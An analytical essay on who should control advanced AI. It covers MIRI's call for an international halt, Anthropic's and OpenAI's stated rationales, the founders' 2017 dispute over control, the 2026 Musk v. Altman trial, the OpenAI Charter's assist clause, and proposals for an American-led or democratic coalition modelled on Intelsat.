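MIRI itself no longer puts its hope in a careful project. At the end of 2020 it announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. The *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, lists an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI as one of MIRI's main objectives. Until recently, MIRI had put more hope in using aligned AI to stop others from building unaligned AI, because such an agreement seemed so obviously hard to enforce.

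Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In 2023 the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum the same year, Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

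The halt was to last "a very long time", according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) described the objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Bensinger, who had defended open discussion of pivotal acts two years earlier, now argued that the US government should not race to superintelligence either. He wanted the United States to lead an alliance to stop the technology. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) summarised his position as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." MIRI has since proposed a treaty.

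MIRI still didn't trust the other developers, but it had stopped believing that even a careful one could align a powerful AI in time, and a lab that can't do that has no good reason to finish first. But Bourgon also wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", only less unlikely than every other plan. Someone more hopeful about alignment, or less hopeful about governments, could use the same reasoning to favor a careful lab.

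### Working at the frontier without seeking sole control

Anthropic gives a milder reason for a safety-minded company to build the most advanced AI. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It adds that if future models are very dangerous, researchers will also need large models to prove it. The company acknowledges that this work might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. It says that after training the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, it prioritized safety research over a public release.

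Anthropic has also called its position a "calculated bet", in a passage that the online commenter kouteiheika quoted in December 2025. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The passage uses the plural "labs", and several companies could follow its advice at once, unlike the advice to finish first and stop the rest, which only one company can follow.

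| | A careful lab as controller | A safety-focused lab at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| **Position it needs** | Far enough ahead to finish its safety work and then act before anyone catches up | Close enough to the front to study the most capable models |
| **Response to careless rivals** | Prevents them from building dangerous AI | Develops safer methods and spreads them |
| **If alignment proves unsolvable** | Has no safe way to use the AI its plan requires | Gathers the evidence and warns the world's institutions |
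| **Who decides to stop dangerous AI** | The lab | Governments and other institutions |

Anthropic says that in "pessimistic scenarios", where nobody can make very advanced AI safe, its role would be to warn the world's institutions so that they could act together. That is much closer to Critch's proposal than to a pivotal act.

The milder rationale also has weaknesses. Andy Matuschak, in notes on Anthropic's essay, complains that it doesn't discuss incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also says it doesn't explain how the company's actions would affect other labs. These were reasonable worries, given that Anthropic later dropped its commitment to pause. Either rationale can also justify going faster, since both assume that somebody will build powerful AI anyway.

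This makes it hard for outsiders to know what a lab wants. Whether it hopes to control AI or only to influence its development, it will hire much the same researchers, buy the same chips and try to stay near the front. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, feared that DeepMind's leader would use AGI to dominate the world, but a rival's suspicion is weak evidence. The labs' public statements suggest that they don't seek such control. Altman has compared the lure of controlling AGI to Tolkien's ring of power and says he wants that power spread widely. Anthropic's constitution for its models instructs them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. None of these labs has yet had a lead long enough to test such statements.

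## OpenAI's founding dispute over control of AGI, and its promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's founders argued over who should control AGI years before anyone could build it. Lawsuits have made many of their emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in order. OpenAI (2024) published its own selection while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk. The company chose the emails and redacted some passages, so the selection favours OpenAI, although it includes an email that criticises both Altman and Musk.

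### Five people to decide

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google, which owned DeepMind, to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

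A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The project would use AI for "individual empowerment", because a future with widely distributed AI seemed the safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Although the plan aimed to distribute AI widely, five people whom the public had not chosen would decide what to do when the good of the world wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

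OpenAI's founders described it as a defence against concentrated power. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence for this description, and he was urging his colleagues at the time to outbid DeepMind for researchers. In April he wrote that they had created OpenAI because nobody should let one company or person control AI. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had similarly suggested in a draft answer for the magazine Wired that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check.

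Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, had already qualified this. In January 2016 he considered that AI might improve very suddenly and that safe AI might be harder to build than unsafe AI. In that case, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Everyone should enjoy the benefits, but OpenAI need not share the science. Musk agreed. The policy may well be sensible, but it lets whoever holds the science control how the benefits reach everyone else.

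### Musk's terms

The founders had started OpenAI to stop one company from getting too far ahead, but by 2017 they were planning to get ahead themselves. They had realised that AGI would cost far more than they had expected. Sutskever wrote in July that OpenAI should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and that with enough money it had a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI would first appear.

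On 21 July, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and suggested this might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company developing AI and hardware from 2018, and finally a "government project", with question marks for the date. He evidently did not expect a private company to hold AGI indefinitely. But in the unredacted part of his email, he doesn't explain which government he meant, who would direct the project or what would make the company hand over its work.

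The founders agreed on a for-profit company and spent about six weeks negotiating its terms. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and to be chief executive. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, reported in early September that Musk sounded fairly firm about owning 50 to 60%. In mid-September he proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats elected by the ordinary shareholders. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would "change quickly" as investors and independent directors joined.

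| Directors | Appointed by Musk | Held by the other three founders | Others | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 57% |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 25% |

Musk expected the board to need about 16 directors if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world", and called 25% his minimum comfort level. He added that the four founders should probably lose if everyone they had invited onto the board truly opposed them.

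This is less extreme than a demand for permanent personal rule, but the end of Musk's control would have depended on the people he appointed. Nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so on a board of seven any two directors could keep a newcomer out. Musk's four appointees could therefore have preserved his majority for as long as they liked, although the same rule would have stopped him from adding more allies to the board.

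Musk later testified that he was OpenAI's largest financial backer and thought his equity should reflect that, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). By OpenAI's account, he also said that he did not care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Brockman and Sutskever recorded that he wanted to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated the job. He also argued that the details of control would probably never matter, because sensible boards hardly ever have battles that are decided by one vote. But that would equally have been a reason for him not to insist on control.

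### The warning of an "AGI dictatorship"

On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they had nearly accepted these terms without thinking through what success would mean, because the idea had seemed too "hubristic" to take seriously. They objected that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but in the negotiations he had shown them that control was extremely important to him. They feared that he would keep control as the company got closer to AGI, even if he did not currently intend to.

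Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that once a company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual and could carry on without anyone who left.

They also used Musk's fear of DeepMind to argue against his own proposal. Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and they shared that worry. They concluded that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when other structures would avoid the danger. This argument works even if Musk was no worse than Hassabis and was unlikely to abuse the role, because it requires only that he might abuse it and that the founders could still choose a different structure before AGI arrived.

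In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever also questioned Altman's motives. They praised his judgement and credited him with standing up to Musk when they had not, but said they had not been able to trust him fully because they did not understand what he wanted. They wrote that his reasons for seeking the title of chief executive had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns had kept them from pressing Musk about control. All four people in the negotiation thus had motives that could distort their judgement about who should be in charge.

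Musk replied within ten minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In January 2018 Musk warned that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and proposed a major expansion of either OpenAI or the AI work at his car company, Tesla. According to OpenAI, he had earlier proposed moving the lab into Tesla, but the lab's staff did not want to go. He left OpenAI's board in February. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at 0% unless it changed dramatically.

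### What the 2026 trial settled

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriching themselves. A jury heard the dispute over control at the trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. According to CTV News, Altman testified that Musk first suggested taking 90% of the equity and later asked for less, but always a majority. Altman said that Musk would not promise in writing to give up long-term control, which made Altman very uncomfortable. He also testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

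Altman described one exchange as "particularly hair-raising". Musk's co-founders had asked him what would happen to his control when he died, and Altman recalled him answering with something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", Bloomberg reported. A controller who wants to set up a lasting order must have an answer to this question, and Musk apparently had not thought much about it.

Altman was a defendant recalling conversations from nearly nine years earlier, and he only paraphrased the remark about the children. The 2017 emails support his claims that Musk wanted a majority and initial control, but they also show that Musk described that control as temporary. Other testimony made Altman look no more suitable to have control. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said that Musk had created chaos among top executives, but also that Altman had undermined her and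 did not always tell the truth. Altman told the court that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk occurred before August 2021 for one claim, August 2022 for another and November 2021 for a third, The American Bazaar reported. The Decoder (2026) noted that the verdict form covered only these time limits, so the jury never ruled on Musk's accusations.

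Musk called the decision a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court. DW reported that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact. In mid-June, The Next Web (2026) was still reporting that his lawyers had said they would appeal. Even a successful appeal would not show who should have controlled AGI, since Musk's claims were about a charity and its money.

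### The promise to stop competing

In January 2018, three weeks before Musk left, Brockman sent him a list of principles for OpenAI. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race that stayed close until the end. The Charter OpenAI published later that year turned this principle into a promise, now often called the assist clause. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

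The clause is a plan for rival labs to combine their efforts voluntarily. Suppose a careful lab is six months ahead of OpenAI and a year ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI keeps competing, the leader can spend at most six months on extra safety work without being overtaken. If OpenAI stops, the leader has a year, and OpenAI's researchers and computers could help it get more done in that time. Neither lab has to attack anyone, which a lab attempting a pivotal act might do. The leader also has less reason to hurry if it already believes OpenAI will keep its promise.

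The plan works less well if a careless lab is only a month behind OpenAI, because the leader gains just one month when OpenAI stops competing. The plan would also leave fewer independent labs able to check the leader. The Charter commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", but helping one project finish first could produce the single controller that the founders feared. OpenAI would need to be confident about what the project's leaders would do if they succeeded.

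The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its typical trigger for assisting a rival is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It doesn't specify whether "success" means building AGI at all or building it safely, and it doesn't define "value-aligned". The term most naturally means that a project shares OpenAI's aims, above all that AGI should benefit everyone, but most labs profess similar aims.

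OpenAI itself would decide whether a project qualifies, even though its staff and investors could lose a great deal if it helped a rival. It would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", so the other project would also have to accept its help. OpenAI's leaders would have to accept that a rival was both ahead and good enough to trust. They could avoid the trigger by putting the rival's chance of success at 45%, and outsiders would find it hard to prove them wrong. In 2018 the obvious candidate was DeepMind, and the founders had just told one another that they feared a dictatorship under its leader.

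### Whether the promise still stands

The promise was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, although several outlets reported that year that OpenAI had dropped it. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* called the promise the most striking deletion from the Charter, and Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) also said it was gone. Both were comparing the Charter with *Our principles*, which Altman published on 26 April and which omits the promise.

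OpenAI had also renewed the commitment only months earlier. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that had objected to the original plan, says that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring. One required the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this one of the key concessions.

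The promise therefore stands, but it would be hard to enforce. Not For Private Gain points out that it would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The attorneys general might sue if OpenAI broke its agreement with them, but they would then have to argue about what "value-aligned" and "close" mean. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can block a model's release on safety grounds, but that is a much weaker power than ordering the company to help a competitor. The foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this rewards speed when caution might serve the public better.

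The restructuring also ended OpenAI's commitment to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern and to exclude it from the technology that its investor Microsoft could use. The foundation now has no special right to govern AGI beyond its safety powers and its power over who sits on the company's board.

*Our principles* suggests a looser kind of cooperation. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Several labs could do this and remain competitors, whereas the assist clause would have OpenAI give up its own attempt to build AGI. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared limits also involves cooperation among developers.

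Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an analysis arguing that the trigger has already been met and that OpenAI should now surrender the race to Anthropic. The analysis identifies Anthropic as the project OpenAI promised to assist because of its safety-focused culture and its method of training models on written principles. Those reasons bear only on whether Anthropic is safety-conscious, which people can dispute now that it has dropped its commitment to pause. For the trigger to be met, Anthropic must also be likely to build AGI within about two years, and before OpenAI. A company that is roughly level with its rival can always say that the rival isn't about to get there first.

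### Five days without Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its most important power and fired Altman. Helen Toner, who was on the board at the time, testified that the cause was "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than any single event (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Sutskever, who had asked in 2017 what Altman's real motives were, was also on the board by then. He confirmed in court that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering his concerns for about a year.

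Altman's removal lasted five days. Most employees threatened to quit in protest. Sutskever signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and later said he was trying to save the company from destruction. Altman came back, and Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley lost their seats.

In 2023 the board had full legal authority to replace Altman as chief executive, but it could not make the decision last. Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk that the ability to leave would be a weak check on a powerful chief executive. The staff's threat to leave turned out to be very strong, but it protected Altman from the board. A defender of Altman could say that the employees corrected a bad decision, and one episode can't show that no board could ever remove the head of a lab. Still, the episode is evidence against relying on a board's legal powers alone, particularly since staff and investors would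 probably have even more reason to keep a successful leader if the lab were close to AGI.

Investors told Altman that they never again wanted a nonprofit board to be able to put their money at risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under the 2025 structure, only the foundation appoints the company's directors, but shareholders can also dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the people on the two boards served on both, so a director who overlooked a problem at the company would often also be responsible for noticing it at the foundation.

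During the crisis, according to press reports, the board also approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. The merger would have joined two leading labs without force, as the assist clause envisages, although the board was looking for a new chief executive and had not declared that Anthropic was close to AGI. His refusal is only weak evidence about whether rivals would combine under better conditions. But a merger needs two willing companies, and a board that has just lost its staff's confidence has little to offer another company.

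### The ring of power

In an April 2026 blog post, Altman made a comparison with Tolkien's ring of power that fits the 2017 emails well. The ring is dangerous to good people because they can imagine the good they would do with it. Brockman and Sutskever similarly feared that Musk would keep control despite sincerely intending to give it up.

Altman proposes sharing the technology so widely that no single actor controls it. But sharing access to AI does not by itself share control over it. A company can offer its models to a billion people and still decide alone what those models may do, when to release the next one and which version to keep for itself. Altman partly acknowledges this in *Our principles*, where he writes that democratic processes, and not just AI labs, should settle the key decisions about AI. He doesn't specify what those processes would be or how they could overrule OpenAI.

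## One nation or a coalition of democracies as the controller

Altman wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI. Democratic governments already have such processes, as well as courts, armies and regular elections in which voters can remove their leaders. People who distrust the labs therefore often propose that the United States, or a group of democracies around it, should control advanced AI. They hope for a benevolent hegemon, a leader strong enough to keep order and generous enough that other countries accept it, and few of them ask for a world government.

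### Hegemonic stability theory

The benevolent-hegemon argument comes from the study of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and so long because no country was stabilising the world economy. A stabilising country had to keep its markets open to other countries' unsold goods, continue lending abroad in bad years and supply emergency credit in a panic. Britain could no longer do this, and the United States was able but unwilling. Kindleberger concluded that the world economy needs exactly one stabiliser. Political scientists later extended his argument to other kinds of international order and named it hegemonic stability theory.

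The theory works best when one country has a very large stake in the outcome. Suppose an inspection system costs 100 a year and brings the world 300 in benefits. A country that receives half the benefits will pay the whole cost and still gain 50, while everyone else shares the other 150 without paying. If ten countries receive 30 each, none will pay for the system alone.

A hegemon that keeps the peace isn't necessarily good for the countries living under it. In *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), the political scientist Duncan Snidal pointed out that a state strong enough to provide order is usually strong enough to make others pay for it, so it can act as a coercive leader rather than a benevolent one that bears the cost itself. If the large country in the example charges the others 100, they still gain 50 between them. If it charges 200, they are worse off than with no inspections,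 even though the inspections work just as well.

Snidal also doubted that the job needs a single leader. If the inspection system costs 100 and is worth 80 to each of two countries, neither would pay for it alone, but each would gain 30 by paying half. A small group of states can therefore sometimes replace a hegemon, which is one reason to consider a coalition.

### Proposals for an American or democratic lead

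Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave superintelligence to a start-up in San Francisco. He expected the core researchers to move to a secure site, but he did not expect outright nationalisation. The government might instead work with the labs much as the Defense Department works with aircraft manufacturers. He thought a chain of command answerable to courts and Congress was safer than a chief executive's discretion.

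Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a large lead over China partly to leave time for alignment work, the same reason a careful lab would want a lead over its rivals. Close allies would help develop the technology, a wider group of countries would share its peaceful benefits, and the United States would use its position to establish rules against the spread of dangerous AI. Under this plan, American leadership would continue after the temporary sprint ended.

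In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for the project in defence supply chains. It did not specify in its recommendation who would control the AGI afterwards or how long the United States should stay ahead.

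Amodei had proposed a coalition the month before, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In this "entente", as he called it, democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and keep chips from their adversaries to gain a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one. They would use it to become militarily superior, and they would offer the benefits of AI to every country that supported them. Eventually even their worst adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to keep competing. Amodei hoped the democracies could turn a temporary advantage into a durable one, which he called an "eternal 1991". A writer in Daily Maverick (2024) found the idea of making the West "stronger and scarier than its enemies" surprising and almost convincing.

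In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei now writes that a coalition with "predominance in powerful AI" could defend itself, contain autocracies and limit how they use AI against their own people. Containment has to last as long as the autocracies do, so a short lead would not be enough. He would not settle for a balance of power, because each generation of AI helps to build the next and whoever leads may become impossible to catch. Even if several powers stayed level, each could use AI to repress its own population so thoroughly that nobody could overthrow it. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would protect anyone, since a very capable AI might locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch.

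Amodei would let democracies use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely. He is less certain about autonomous weapons. He mainly fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might need to oversee such weapons.

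Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the coalition in more detail. Its members would share chips and chip-making equipment, deny that equipment to adversaries, defend one another and coordinate their safety rules. They would have to reject AI-powered repression, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would admit more countries over time, ideally the whole world. It would be a collective hegemon and not a singleton, because no single agency could overrule its members. It would come close to being a singleton only if the members learned to act together on everything important.

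The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control AGI, so a coalition that won the race might lose control of the AGI it built. Amodei would have to answer that a larger lead gives the coalition time to solve alignment, which depends on the coalition slowing down once it is ahead.

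Other critics doubt that the democracies would behave well. A writer in the magazine Current Affairs objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while supplying AI to a US government that had "just invaded one sovereign country". Amodei concedes that safeguards against abuse are already eroding in some democracies. A hegemon that intends to lead for decades needs a long run of decent governments. If each four-year term carried a 4% chance of producing a government that would abuse the lead, the chance of at least one such government within 48 years would be 39%. A coalition reduces this danger only if the other members can stop a member that abuses the lead.

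### One Western project or several

Amodei's coalition could include many competing labs, but a Manhattan Project would probably merge them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines what a merger would change.

Merging Western AI companies into one project would remove most of the racing between them. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still compete, and regulators might restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also has some benefits. Rival labs inspect one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products when customers can tell which products are safer.

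Merging the American AI projects could either lengthen or shorten their lead over China. Suppose that separate American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If pooling their chips saved the Americans four months, their lead would grow from six months to ten, and they could spend the extra time on safety. But if China responded by merging its own projects and saved six months, the American lead would shrink to four. Bureaucracy and weaker innovation could also slow the merged project, and China might try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson add that politicians who had promoted the merger as a way to beat China might find it hard to pause at the crucial moment, however far ahead they were.

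Security matters because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, has the model. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government expertise. It would also be a more tempting target and might attract serious attacks earlier. If it grew bigger than all the separate projects combined, it could have more staff and buildings to guard. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would make the weights harder to steal but would also lead thieves to put more effort into stealing them. They expect it to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the resources and would have an even stronger motive.

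Critics of a single Western project worry most that it would concentrate power. With no Western rival, fewer people outside the project would have both the skill and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the US government, since a president can work more closely with one project than with five. A small group planning a coup could more easily keep the strongest AI for itself or train it to be secretly loyal to the group.

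A good design could reduce these dangers. The project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a monopoly would share its models only because a policy required it, and a policy is easier to reverse than the competitive pressure that makes ordinary companies sell their products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would clearly stop a project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful enough.

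They conclude that a single project is "probably net bad", but say that the matter is very uncertain and that nobody should be confident a merger would be good. They might change their minds if separate companies could not protect their model weights, if regulating the race between Western developers proved hopeless, or if China could not speed up in response. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the chance of disaster from misaligned AI is below 10%. If a merger cut that chance by a fifth but added a 5% chance of dictatorship, someone who started at 10% would see the risk from misalignment fall by two percentage points, less than the five points of added dictatorship risk. Someone who started at 50% would see it fall by ten points, and would favour the merger if the two disasters were equally bad.

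Advocates of a merger sometimes argue that it will happen anyway, because training costs keep rising, the leader will pull away or the government will step in. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one, and that governments can work through defence contracts without merging projects. They suggest that, to stop the leader from pulling away, it could be required to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several. For instance, a central body could approve the largest training runs while several companies carry them out.

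### A coalition with fixed votes

In a January 2026 note, Forethought asks what kind of project would be best if the first one to build AGI became a de facto world government. It presents its recommendations as more attractive if that outcome is likely, but doesn't claim they are right overall.

The note argues for a government-led project over a company-led one because company boards were not designed to hold political power. An AI built by a company would by default answer to the chief executive or the largest shareholders. The note also predicts that a government would take over any company that built such an AI, probably in a hurry and without consulting its allies. It recommends that several governments run the project together, so that if one turned authoritarian the others could oppose it.

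Forethought proposes giving each country a weighted share of the votes, fixed in advance. If votes followed population, a country could seize control after AGI by creating digital citizens, or by producing children in artificial wombs and having robots raise them. If every country had one vote, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed weights prevent both problems, but they would become less representative as populations changed. Forethought therefore proposes making the whole arrangement explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, when people will have had longer to think and will have better AI to help them.

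Forethought's most controversial recommendation for an international AGI project is to let only democracies govern it. One reason is that the United States is unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy, and might build AGI alone if others insisted on one. Another is that letting everyone govern might make authoritarian rule more likely. Forethought infers this from a survey of 24 countries, in which 64% of respondents approved of having a strong leader or the army run their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

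The survey is a weak basis for such a large exclusion. It records what people think of strong leaders in their own countries, and someone who would welcome one at home might strongly oppose a foreign one who ruled the world. Nearly a third of respondents in the coalition's likely members also approved of strong leaders, so those countries might themselves turn to such leaders during the project's life.

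Forethought also argues that a global democracy would add little representation. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. Most beings with moral status, such as future people, animals and digital minds, would have no vote in either arrangement.

Counting people in powers of ten makes sense if the aim is to include many different moral views, because each additional million people will mostly repeat views that somebody already holds. A random sample of 800 million people would contain almost every view in the world, but the citizens of a few rich democracies are not a random sample. A vote also protects the person who casts it, and a coalition of 800 million people leaves nine-tenths of humanity without a vote in it. A farmer in Bangladesh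 gains no protection from somebody in Ohio having similar values.

Forethought recognises that governments outside the coalition might fear a coming world government and respond by stealing model weights, neglecting safety or attacking data centres. The note proposes giving them a large share of the benefits and credible promises that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. It is not obvious what would make these promises credible, because the case for a single controller assumes that powerful actors break agreements unless someone enforces them, and nobody could enforce an agreement against a coalition that had already won.

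### The Intelsat precedent

The main historical model for this coalition is Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells its history. In 1961 the United States was losing the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and President Kennedy publicly committed it to building a global system. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in August 1962 to set up the system with other countries. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. The first satellite launched in April 1965, and in 1969 the network reached every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the moon landing.

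Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a dispute over certain matters, such as the budget or launches, lasted more than 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

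The Europeans accepted American control because it was temporary. They expected to catch up technologically and bargain from a stronger position later. Negotiations for a permanent agreement opened in 1969. The agreement took effect in February 1973, capped the American share at 40% and took the management away from COMSAT. Competing domestic and regional systems then developed, fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

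Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* turns this history into a draft treaty. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because they supply essential parts of the chip industry.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Draft AGI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
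| **American votes** | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
| **Who does the work** | COMSAT manages, other companies build | Intelsat takes over management by 1979 | One or more companies under contract |
| **Rival systems** | Members may not set them up | Members may, after following a procedure | Members need permission for the largest training runs |
| **End of the arrangement** | Members must negotiate a new one | Privatisation in 2001 | A new one within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if sooner |

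With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide every ordinary question alone. Major decisions, such as whom to hire, when to release a model and what values to give it, would need two-thirds. The other eight founders would hold 15%, so the United States could barely reach two-thirds with all of their votes, at 67%. However, the treaty also lets companies buy non-voting shares. If companies bought the whole 23% set aside for later investors as non-voting shares, and only voting shares counted toward the total, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions alone. The author's summary prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the treaty text omits that requirement.

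This weakens the main reason for a coalition, which was that the other members could resist if one government turned authoritarian. The proposal's physical safeguards might matter more than its votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The author admits that the United States might not tolerate those switches, and suggests that each country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

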